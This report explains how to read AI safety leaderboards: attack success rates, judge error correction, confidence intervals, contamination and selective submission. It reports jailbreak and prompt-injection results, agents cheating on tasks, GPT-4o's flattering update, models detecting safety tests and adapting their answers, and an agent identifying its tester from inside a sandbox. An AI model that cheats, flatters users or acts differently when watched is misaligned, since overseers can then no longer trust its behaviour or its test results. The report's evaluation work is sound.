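The relevant number of attempts depends on the product. Anyone can retry without penalty on an anonymous public chatbot, so its operator needs success rates for many attempts. A company that suspends an employee's access after two refused requests can put more weight on the single-attempt rate. An agent that reads email could fail on any message, and a scammer can send hundreds, so a single-attempt rate would greatly understate the risk.

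### Test conditions that differ between models

Two models can face the same prompts and the same counting rule and still not get the same test. A buyer should check at least these conditions before comparing their rates:

- who hosted each model, and with what filters
- whether the developer's safeguards were on
- how much reasoning the model did before answering
- whether the attacker could continue the conversation
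- whether the tester used the developer interface or the consumer product
- whether the judge saw the model's reasoning as well as its answer
- how strong the attacks were against each model

Differences in hosting cause some of the largest mismatches. Artificial Analysis leaves out safety filters only for open-weight models, to simulate how a motivated attacker would use each model. That suits a government asking which model a criminal would prefer, although the test may still understate the risk from open-weight models. Their guardrails can probably all be removed, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. A company that plans to add its own filter to an open-weight model would learn less, because the test doesn't include that filter.

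Attack success rates measure different things depending on whether a model's safeguards are on or off. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results both before and after they add safeguards. In an example with older models, o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75% on a multiple-choice test of dangerous chemistry knowledge. When the testers turned those questions into dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with 50% and o1 with less than 15%. The knowledge scores show what could happen if the safeguards failed, and the compliance rates show how well the safeguards worked against those particular requests. Comparing one model's knowledge score with another's compliance rate would therefore be meaningless.

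A model's reasoning setting can affect its attack success rate as much as the choice of model. In Cisco's tests of 15 proprietary models, the success rate of attacks spread over a conversation was 44.83 percentage points lower for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on than with it off. Customers often can't see which setting a product uses. A ranking entry should therefore name the setting, as the security company F5 does in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* with labels such as "Grok 4.7 High".

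In Cisco's tests, follow-up messages didn't affect all models equally. When the attacker could continue the conversation, attack success rates rose by more than 54 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and for Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning, but fell for all three of Amazon's Nova models. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 had similar rates with single messages, 2.19% and 2.74%, but their rates in longer conversations were 11.16% and 24.68%. A buyer of a customer-service chatbot would want the rates for longer conversations.

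In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which found that 14% of their October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, including one in three from Claude and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit says it got comparable results through the web interface, which makes Anthropic's explanation less likely. The test measured accuracy and involved no attacks, but red-teamers could also run some of their prompts through both interfaces to check whether the results differ.

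The developer interface also gives an attacker more options for jailbreaks. Some of the techniques that Timm and colleagues collected for FAR.AI's ranking change the model's standing instructions or invent earlier turns of the conversation, which someone using an ordinary chat app usually can't do. FAR.AI's results are therefore more relevant to a company building on the developer interface than to one buying chat subscriptions for its staff.

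The comparison also depends on which parts of a response the judge sees. The cloud company Ubicloud compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models and found cases where the visible answer was a refusal but the reasoning before it contained the forbidden content. A benchmark that scores only the answer would count these cases as passes. Whether that is fair depends on whether the product shows its reasoning to users or stores it where others can read it.

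A low rate may also just mean that the attacks were weak. PromptArmor, which sells protection against prompt injection, says its prompt injection test, *FrontierBreach*, is the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. That is hard to reconcile with Gray Swan's 2.5% rate for the same model, which implies at least a few successes. But a model that resists every attack in one test may well fail another with better attacks.

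Giving every model identical attacks can be unfair if the attacks come from tests on one model, because its developer may already have fixed those weaknesses, or the attacks may suit that model especially well. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI instead used the public injection that worked best against each model, so the models faced different attacks chosen with the same effort. This is closer to what a real attacker would do, but identical attacks make it easier to compare how two models respond to the same trick. Evaluators should report which approach they used.

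A difference in conditions doesn't always ruin a comparison. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, says it tested the models under "identical conditions", but the technical report lists several differences:

| Model | Reasoning level | Maximum length of a response, in tokens (short pieces of text) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Medium in stage 1, then high | 128,000 |
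| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium in stage 1, then high | 128,000 |
| Grok 4.5 | High | 30,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | High | 8,192 |

Timm and colleagues explain that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, since it has more opportunity to detect the attack. Claude and GPT, the two strongest models, were therefore at a disadvantage in the first stage, yet FAR.AI still found no universal jailbreaks against them. The shorter limit could have helped Gemini by cutting off harmful answers, but the team found possible cut-offs in fewer than 0.1% of cases. The test conditions were not identical, but neither difference can explain why Claude and GPT did better.

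A buyer can reason the same way about other reports. If the model with the better score was tested under harder conditions, the comparison is still informative. If it had extra filters or more reasoning, those might account for its entire advantage, and the buyer would need to know whether its own product will have them.

### Whether the leaderboards agree

If rankings that use different methods put models in the same order, a buyer can be more confident that the order doesn't depend on one tester's choices. This is hard to check because two leaderboards often list different versions of a model. For example, FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, while F5 added GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna the following month.

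F5 publishes a security index called CASI, in which higher scores are better. F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap, Security Is Not* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered at the top in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* has a broader index, with four dimensions based partly on the EU AI Act. The table compares pairs of models that appear on two lists under the same version name.

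| Models | First list | Second list | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI, July 2026: 0 and 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | F5, August 2026: top and bottom | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | FAR.AI, week of June 29, 2026: 0 and 18 | EuroSafeAI, June 2026: 76 and 73 out of 100 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast | Cisco, 2026: 24.68% and more than 56% in longer conversations | EuroSafeAI, June 2026: 75 and 66 | Yes, with Grok's reasoning off |
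| Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 | Gray Swan, December 2026: cheating in 14.1% and 50.9% of runs | F5, later undated edition: 93.05 and 93.31 | No |

Three of the four pairs have the same order on both lists, which is mildly encouraging. But two unrelated lists would agree on about half of all pairs by chance, so four pairs can't show much. The order of the third pair also depends on whether Grok 4.1 Fast has reasoning on. With reasoning on, its rate in Cisco's test would be between 11% and 44%, so it might beat GPT-5.4.

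Lists can also rank models in the same order but differ on whether a model is safe enough. EuroSafeAI gives DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 out of 100, only three points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, and grades both "Good". In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. One public jailbreak, written for the previous model, worked without changes. EuroSafeAI's index covers more than resistance to attack, so both results could be correct, but a buyer who saw only the grade would not know how easily attackers got past the safeguards.

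The disagreement over Grok 4.7 probably also comes from measuring different things. F5 tests security, while Gray Swan's cheating test gives agents ordinary work with no attacker.

Grok's position in F5's own index has also changed quickly. F5 Labs (2026) gave Grok 4.3 a score of 16.25 in July, and Grok 4.7 High ranked third in the later edition. xAI may have greatly improved its safeguards, or the high reasoning setting may account for much of the rise.

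A model's CASI score can change between editions even when its name stays the same. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08 in July, 97.62 in the August 6 edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) and 98.00 in the later one. The rise of about 4.5 points from July to August is nearly twice the 2.3-point gap between second and sixth place in the later edition. Comparisons of two models on CASI should therefore use scores from the same edition.

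A rank correlation would summarise the agreement between the two rankings in one number, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. With only two shared models, it can only be 1 or −1, which is useless. Comparing developers instead of exact model versions gives four to rank. FAR.AI's July ranking had Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first, then Google, then xAI. On Gray Swan's cheating test in December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and xAI's Grok 4.7.

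The rank correlation between these two orders is 0.95, but with only four developers, one random order in twelve would match FAR.AI's just as well. The models are also months apart, and choosing one flagship per developer leaves out Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated more than any other model. At most, the result suggests that some developers take more care than others over several kinds of risk.

Correlations within one tester's work can't establish whether two models' attack success rates are comparable either. The 0.93 correlation between FAR.AI's random and expert attacks comes from one set of goals and one judge. Gray Swan ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon in the same order for chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating, but the chemical and biological tests are so similar that they hardly count as separate evidence.

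The existing overlap justifies avoiding a model that does very badly on two independent tests of the same risk, as Grok 4.5 did in the summer of 2026, but it isn't enough to choose between two models near the top. When lists disagree, the buyer should give more weight to the one that tests the planned use. For an agent that works unattended, a buyer choosing between Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.7 should care much more about the 37-point gap in cheating than about the quarter-point gap on F5's index.

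## How scoring errors and small samples change a result

Attack success rates can be misleading even when two models are given the same test under the same conditions. The judge may misclassify responses, some of the prompts may be harmless, or the test may be too short to rule out chance. A longer test reduces the effect of chance but doesn't fix the other two problems.

### From the true rate to the measured rate

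A judge makes a false positive when it flags a failed attack as a success, and a false negative when it misses a real success. Its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of real successes it flags.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 attacks really succeed. A judge with a true-positive rate of 90% flags 180 of them. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also flags 80 of the 800 failures. The measured rate is 260 out of 1,000, or 26%, although the true rate is 20%. In general:

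Expected measured rate = (true-positive rate × true rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true rate))

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how one judge can make two equally vulnerable models look different. In their example, half of the attacks on each model really succeed, and the judge classifies 80% of responses correctly for both. The expected measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. The formula gives the error rates that would produce those figures:

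| Model | True rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Judge's accuracy | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| B | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

A buyer would conclude that Model B was easier to attack, and the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that found a similar problem with real models. Two judges often scored one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models.

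### Correcting the measured rate

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true rate:

True rate = (measured rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

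FAR.AI's judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks, so its true-positive rate was 76.4%. Correcting for these errors raises a measured jailbreak rate of 20% to (20 − 2.3) ÷ (76.4 − 2.3), or about 24%, and lowers a measured rate of 3% to about 1%.

The two corrections go in opposite directions because the balance between false positives and missed successes depends on the true attack success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. When nearly all attacks fail, a judge with even a small false-positive rate can wrongly count more successes than it misses. For FAR.AI's judge, the two kinds of error cancel out at a true rate of about 9%.

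The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. FAR.AI's 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so a measured 3% could correspond to a true rate from zero to about 2.5%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, a judge has a false-positive rate of 30%, misses 10% of positives and marks 30% of responses as positive. Even with unlimited test responses, an interval narrower than ten percentage points would require about 200 human-labelled responses.

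Correcting a judge's scores with the same error rates for every model can make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. A method that used separate human labels for each model put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. The arithmetic is the same when a judge scores attacks instead of exam answers.

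### How FAR.AI checked its judge

FAR.AI's judge consists of three automated evaluators, all running on GPT-5.4-mini. One scores how fully a response complies with the harmful request, one scores its relevance, and one checks it against a list of harmful details. A response counts as a success only if it passes all three, which helps explain why the judge produces more false negatives than false positives.

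Timm and colleagues compared this judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled the responses after practising on ten shared examples. Two people independently labelled 20% of the responses and agreed closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The judge and the first human labels disagreed on 84 responses. Reviewers relabelled those 84 without seeing the earlier verdicts and agreed with the judge on 18. This lowered the judge's false-positive rate from 2.9% to 2.3% and its false-negative rate from 28.5% to 23.6%. The relabelling probably corrected human mistakes, but because it covered only the disagreements, it could only improve the judge's apparent accuracy. Any response that both the judge and the first labeller had got wrong still counted as correct.

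The judge also missed more real jailbreaks in biology (33%) than in cyber (11%). An attack had to succeed on 75% of a field's requests to count as a universal jailbreak. If the judge missed a third of successes at random, a biology attack that worked on every request would score about 67% and would usually fall short. These misses may partly explain why the tests found no universal biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They can't be the whole explanation, because ten expert-chosen attacks did pass the threshold in biology against Grok 4.3.

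The judge missed similar shares of real jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), which supports comparing Google's and xAI's models. No miss rate can be calculated for Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the second review found no real jailbreaks among the 100 responses sampled from each of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The human labels are still direct evidence that successful attacks on those two older models were rare.

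### Why the choice of responses to label matters

The other 400 responses came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of responses that the judge had flagged as jailbreaks and responses it had not. This sampling finds both kinds of error efficiently, but it can distort the error rates.

The final labels imply that the judge flagged 194 of these responses, and 188 of those were real jailbreaks. Of the 206 it didn't flag, 58 (28%) were also real jailbreaks. In a full test, the judge might flag far fewer than half of the responses. The unflagged group would then be much larger and could contain many more missed jailbreaks.

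The table shows how much this could matter. The second column applies the correction using FAR.AI's published error rates. The last two columns instead show the results if the judge's verdicts are right as often as they were in the sample of 400.

| Responses flagged in the full test | True rate from the published error rates | True rate if verdicts are equally reliable | Real jailbreaks missed in that case |
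|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 63% | 23% |
| 20% | 24% | 42% | 54% |
| 5% | 4% | 32% | 85% |

The two methods agree when the full test has about the same mix as the sample, and differ greatly when the judge flags few responses. The 32% is probably too high, because a test with so few flagged responses would contain many flat refusals, which are easy to score. The corrected 24% for a measured 20% is also less certain than the formula implies. A tester can fix this by weighting the flagged and unflagged responses by their actual shares of the full test.

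In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label only responses that an automated judge had already flagged, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have wasted their budget. Their 6,642 labels are good evidence about false alarms, but can't show how many harmful responses that first judge missed.

### Prompts that broke no policy

Bad prompts can make a test's results misleading even when every response is scored correctly. In Chu and colleagues' set of prompts, discussed earlier, only one of the ten about political activities clearly asks for something that OpenAI prohibited. It asks for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it in the sample responses that Chu's team published.

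Several of the other prompts ask whether a model can do something without giving it enough detail to do it. One asks for persuasive scripts for calling constituents, and Llama 3 answered with a template so generic that Chouldechova and colleagues doubt it counts as persuasive. Chu's team reported success rates above 80% for political prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy, but many of the responses counted as successes may have been ordinary helpful answers.

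Harmless prompts mislabelled as harmful can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose a test has 80 harmful prompts and 20 mislabelled ones. A model that refuses all the harmful prompts and answers all the harmless ones gets an attack success rate of 20%. A second model answers ten harmful prompts and refuses everything else, so it gets 10%. The second model ranks first, although it is more dangerous and less useful.

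Comparisons between subjects can also mislead, because testers rarely check that the prompts in each subject are equally difficult. For example, Arena's agents complied with more fraud requests than cyberattack requests, but the fraud requests may have been milder.

FAR.AI took more care with its technical questions. Its outside experts rated whether each request made scientific sense, had much legitimate use, and could be reworded to sound harmless without changing its substance. A buyer can do a rougher check by reading 20 prompts from a test and asking whether a good answer to each would cause concern. If the prompts are private, the publisher should at least describe who reviewed them and how.

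### How far automated judges disagree

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, gave the same 596 responses to four automated judges. Three people had already labelled each response, and by majority vote about 45% were harmful. One judge was a classifier trained for the HarmBench benchmark, and the others were small general-purpose models instructed to act as judges. The measured rates below follow from Gao's results.

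| Judge | Harmful responses it caught | Flagged responses that were really harmful | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A publisher could therefore have reported anything from 3% to 53% from the same responses. Gao didn't tune the instructions for the three general models, and larger models would probably do better. The range is still a good reason to ask which judge a publisher used.

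Gao suggests multiplying the measured rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. For the classifier, this gives about 44%, close to the human figure. This correction doesn't help with the Qwen judges, which mainly err by missing harmful responses.

The HarmBench classifier doesn't do as well on every test. Schwinn and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses to several kinds of attack, so guessing would be right half the time. Its accuracy was as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack. Those responses were unusually hard to score because another judge had flagged all of them. But a test that repeats attacks until a judge reports a success will also collect many such responses.

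False positives matter much more when an attack makes repeated attempts. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 2.3% would produce at least one false success in 50 failed attempts at one request about 69% of the time. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after they corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

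A response's style can also affect how a judge scores it. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of responses could raise a judge's false-negative rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If a model's usual style causes a judge to miss more harmful responses, that model will look safer than it is.

Using several judges helps reveal these problems but doesn't always solve them. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlations between judges' verdicts on individual responses and recommends reporting results from more than one judge. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong, so a majority vote among automated judges is a poor substitute for human labels.

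Rankings may be more stable than success rates. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compared a keyword judge with a language-model judge across 79 models. The keyword judge reported higher success rates, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.87. This gives some support to comparisons between models at the top and bottom of a long list.

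The choice of judge can reverse the order of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% when scored by a language-model judge.

### Small counts and zero counts

Even with perfect prompts and a perfect judge, a measured rate would vary from one sample to the next. A 95% confidence interval indicates how much, but the usual textbook formula works badly for small counts. When no attacks in a test succeed, the formula gives an interval of zero to zero, which wrongly implies the test proved that attacks never succeed.

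FAR.AI uses the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. If *p* is the measured rate and *n* is the number of trials, the interval is:

[*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + z²/*n*), with z = 1.96

For FAR.AI's random attacks, 63 universal jailbreaks in 1,000 gives an interval of 5.0% to 8.0%, and 18 in 1,000 gives 1.1% to 2.8%. The intervals don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

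For a count of zero, the rule of three mentioned earlier puts the upper limit at roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. It works because, if each trial has a probability *p* of success, the chance of no successes in 1,000 independent trials is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is about 5% at *p* = 0.3% and lower at any higher rate. The table gives the limits for several test sizes:

| Trials with no successes | Highest plausible success rate |
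|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

These limits assume that the judge detects every real success. If it misses 23.6% of them, detecting none in 1,000 single-response trials is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

Estimates of the highest plausible rate also assume that the trials are independent. Gray Swan's cheating test repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and an agent may well do the same thing every time. If an agent never cheated in 125 separate scenarios, its highest plausible cheating rate would be 2.4%. If the 125 runs were instead 25 scenarios repeated five times, with the same result each time, it would be 11%. Testing more scenarios is therefore usually more informative than repeating the same ones.

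### Why neighbouring ranks may not differ

A ranking of 20 equally safe models would still put one of them first. The top two models in Gray Swan's cheating test, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs. In a test with 125 runs, 0.8% is one run, with a Wilson interval of 0.1% to 4.4%. This result gives a buyer no good reason to prefer Astra to Sol.

Detecting a difference between two low attack success rates takes a large test. Suppose the true rate is 3% for one model and 5% for another. A test would need about 1,500 independent responses from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 200 responses each, the expected result is 6 successes against 10, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

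The best way to compare two neighbouring models is to calculate an interval for the difference between their rates. If both models faced the same prompts, Fiedler recommends pairing their results by prompt. This often gives a narrower interval because it removes some of the variation caused by prompt difficulty. If each model's own interval overlaps the other's, that doesn't prove the models are equally safe.

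A narrow interval can still miss the true value, because it usually leaves out the judge's errors. On Fiedler's maths questions, Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate than Qwen, but one judge's raw scores put it 4.6 points behind, with an interval of 1.6 to 7.8 points. More questions would have narrowed that interval around the wrong value. When two models are close, a small difference in how accurately the judge scores them can decide which one ranks higher.

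### What a publisher should disclose

A publisher with a small budget should start by having people label some of the responses, because nobody can correct the measured rates without those labels. If the labels show that the judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result. The following list draws on the recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues, Fiedler and Gao:

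- what counts as a successful attack, with examples of borderline responses
- who checked that the prompts were harmful, and how many prompts they rejected
- the judge's name, version, instructions and thresholds
- the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates for each model and type of attack, with the number of human labels behind them
- how the publisher chose the responses to label, and what share of all responses the judge flagged
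- both the raw and the corrected rates, and whether the correction used the same error rates for every model
- the number of separate goals, attempts and successes
- confidence intervals for the rates and for the differences between neighbouring models, with a note on whether they include the judge's errors
- results from a second judge, especially where it changes the order of the models

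## Whether a published score holds for the model in use today

A well-run test measures a model as it was on a particular day. By the time a buyer reads the score, the provider may have changed the product. The score may also have come from a version the public never received, or from weaker attacks than people use now. Some models also behave differently when they detect a safety test.

### Changes under the same name

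In April 2025, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT without giving it a new name. The updated model was so eager to flatter its users that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A flattery test run earlier that month would not have detected the change, and one run while the update was live would have been out of date by May.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a larger repair, to a model built for long tasks and available only to some OpenAI staff. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. Test results from before the pause would be weak evidence of how the restored system behaves.

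Some changes improve a score more than they improve the product. For example, a developer could block the exact attacks in the report FAR.AI shared with it. If Grok 4.5 then did much better on a rerun of those attacks, a buyer would still want to see its results on new ones.

Dated version names help with part of this problem. Many providers offer business customers a model under both a general name, which points to the newest version, and a dated name, which points to one specific version. The trained network behind a dated name normally stays the same, but the provider can still change the filters around it. A company that runs its own copy of an open-weight model controls both the network and the filters.

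Two warning signs are a score listed under a general model name with no test date and a score that changes between editions of a ranking, as Claude Sonnet 5's did on F5's index. The model, its filters or the index itself could have changed. A buyer can watch for changes by using the model's dated name and rerunning a fixed set of its own prompts every month. With 200 prompts, a rise in failures from 2% to 10% (from 4 to 20) would be obvious, but a rise from 2% to 3% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

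### Training on the test

Developers gather much of their training text from the web, where public test questions circulate, so a model can train on a test without anyone intending it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much familiar material can help, using data from Chatbot Arena, a ranking of general ability based on users' votes. Raising the share of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a test with similar questions from 23.5% to 49.9%.

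That experiment was about ability, but a model could presumably learn the style of a refusal test in the same way. It would then refuse requests worded like those in the test but answer the same requests when a customer words them differently.

Gray Swan keeps its questions private for this reason, but anyone who tests a model through its developer's own service has to send the developer the questions, which the developer could keep. Singh and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers that collect prompts through their own services.

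Keeping questions private also hides mistakes in them. Chouldechova and colleagues could find the harmless prompts in Chu's set only because they could read them. Private questions are probably still better for a leaderboard that people use to choose products, provided somebody independent can inspect them.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one way to arrange an inspection. Under an agreement from November 2026, staff from Transluce, an outside research group, will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The pilot covers a developer's own tests, but a leaderboard's operators could give a reviewer similar access.

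A reader can sometimes detect that a model was trained on a test by comparing its scores on the public and private questions. For example, a model that does much better on AILuminate's public practice prompts than on the private ones was probably trained on the public set. If a test has only public questions, a buyer can write 50 new ones on the same subjects and check whether the model does much worse on them.

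### Choosing which version to submit

Singh and colleagues also found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in the month or so before it released Llama 4. The version on a leaderboard may not be the one released to the public. The Llama 4 Maverick that ranked near the top in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

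Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when every version is equally good. If scores vary by chance, the best of 27 will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. The same applies to safety tests. Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a model with 200 attacks each, and every version has a true attack success rate of 5%. The lowest measured rate will average about 2.8%, or about 3.7% with three versions.

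The study, which covered 243 models and about two million comparisons, also found that the organisers had quietly stopped testing 205 of the models, although they listed only 47 as retired. Once a model stops being compared with new ones, its rating may no longer mean much.

The organisers disputed the study, replying that any developer was welcome to submit more models, so those that tested fewer had not been treated unfairly. This addresses the charge of favouritism better than the statistical problem, because scores would be inflated even if every developer could test 27 versions. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the ranking. The researchers recommend publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time.

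Chatbot Arena ranked models by ability, and the study doesn't show that anyone has done the same on a safety leaderboard. But the company behind Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, also publishes the safety ranking of agents described earlier. Arena can download the open-weight models in that ranking itself, so its submission rules will matter more when it adds closed models.

The risk is lower when the tester uses the same product customers get. Gray Swan says it tests each new release and publishes every result, though it also sells private tests to developers. A buyer should be suspicious of a ranking entry labelled "experimental" or "preview" and ask the supplier how many versions it tested before choosing which one to report.

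### Attacks that adapt

A model that resists static attacks may still do badly against adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but attacks tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

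Those were mainly research defences, so the gap for a commercial product with several layers of filters may be smaller, though it probably isn't zero. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks against "the best defended systems". Timm and colleagues list this technique among the methods they left out of FAR.AI's ranking. The announcement came before the release of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so neither it nor FAR.AI's zeros show whether those models would withstand the technique.

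GLM-5.2 showed a similar gap in CAISI's hijacking tests, where it resisted the best public attack but not the automated search.

A bad static score is therefore much more reliable than a good one, because a model that fixed attacks already break will also be broken by adaptive ones. How much a very low rate shows depends on how much effort the attackers made and whether they could see the model's replies. "No successes in 1,000 fixed attacks" and "no successes after 200 hours of work by skilled testers" are both useful results, but the first measures resistance to a set list of attacks, while the second measures resistance to sustained effort by skilled people. The best reports show how the success rate rises with the attacker's time or budget.

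### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In the November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker recalled first seeing it arise spontaneously in Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases.

References to tests have appeared far more often in the reasoning of later models. According to Forkast, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found them in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% from GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure may mean that the newer model detected fewer tests, or that it detected them without writing this down. Chinese models can have the same problem. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 60% for evaluation awareness, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI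 models are learning to detect safety tests*.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) addresses this question. Alignment here means whether a model reliably acts as its developer intends. The company says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a summary of a news report. A model may then give the answer that evaluators expect, so OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs agents that search for misbehaviour.

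Hiding a test from a capable agent is hard. A fake tool that returns inconsistent data can reveal the test. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite some precautions.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they notice a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models, working as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in the middle of long tasks, both in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use.

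Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the agents about the test. Telling them that it was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real objective shifted the results substantially in one direction, and telling them a false one shifted the results in the other. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use, so a safety score can make a model look worse than it is.

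*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2. The experiment added one line to a task that tempts agents to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used only one, obviously artificial task. But it raises the worrying possibility that Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on Gray Swan's tracker is partly due to the model recognising the scenarios as tests.

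A good report states how often the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and gives separate results for the runs where it did and didn't. Suppose a model mentions this in 600 of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 1% of them, but misbehaves in 10% of the other 400. The overall rate is 4.6%, but the 10% rate is probably a better guide to real use. Even 10% could be too low if the model sometimes notices a test without mentioning it.

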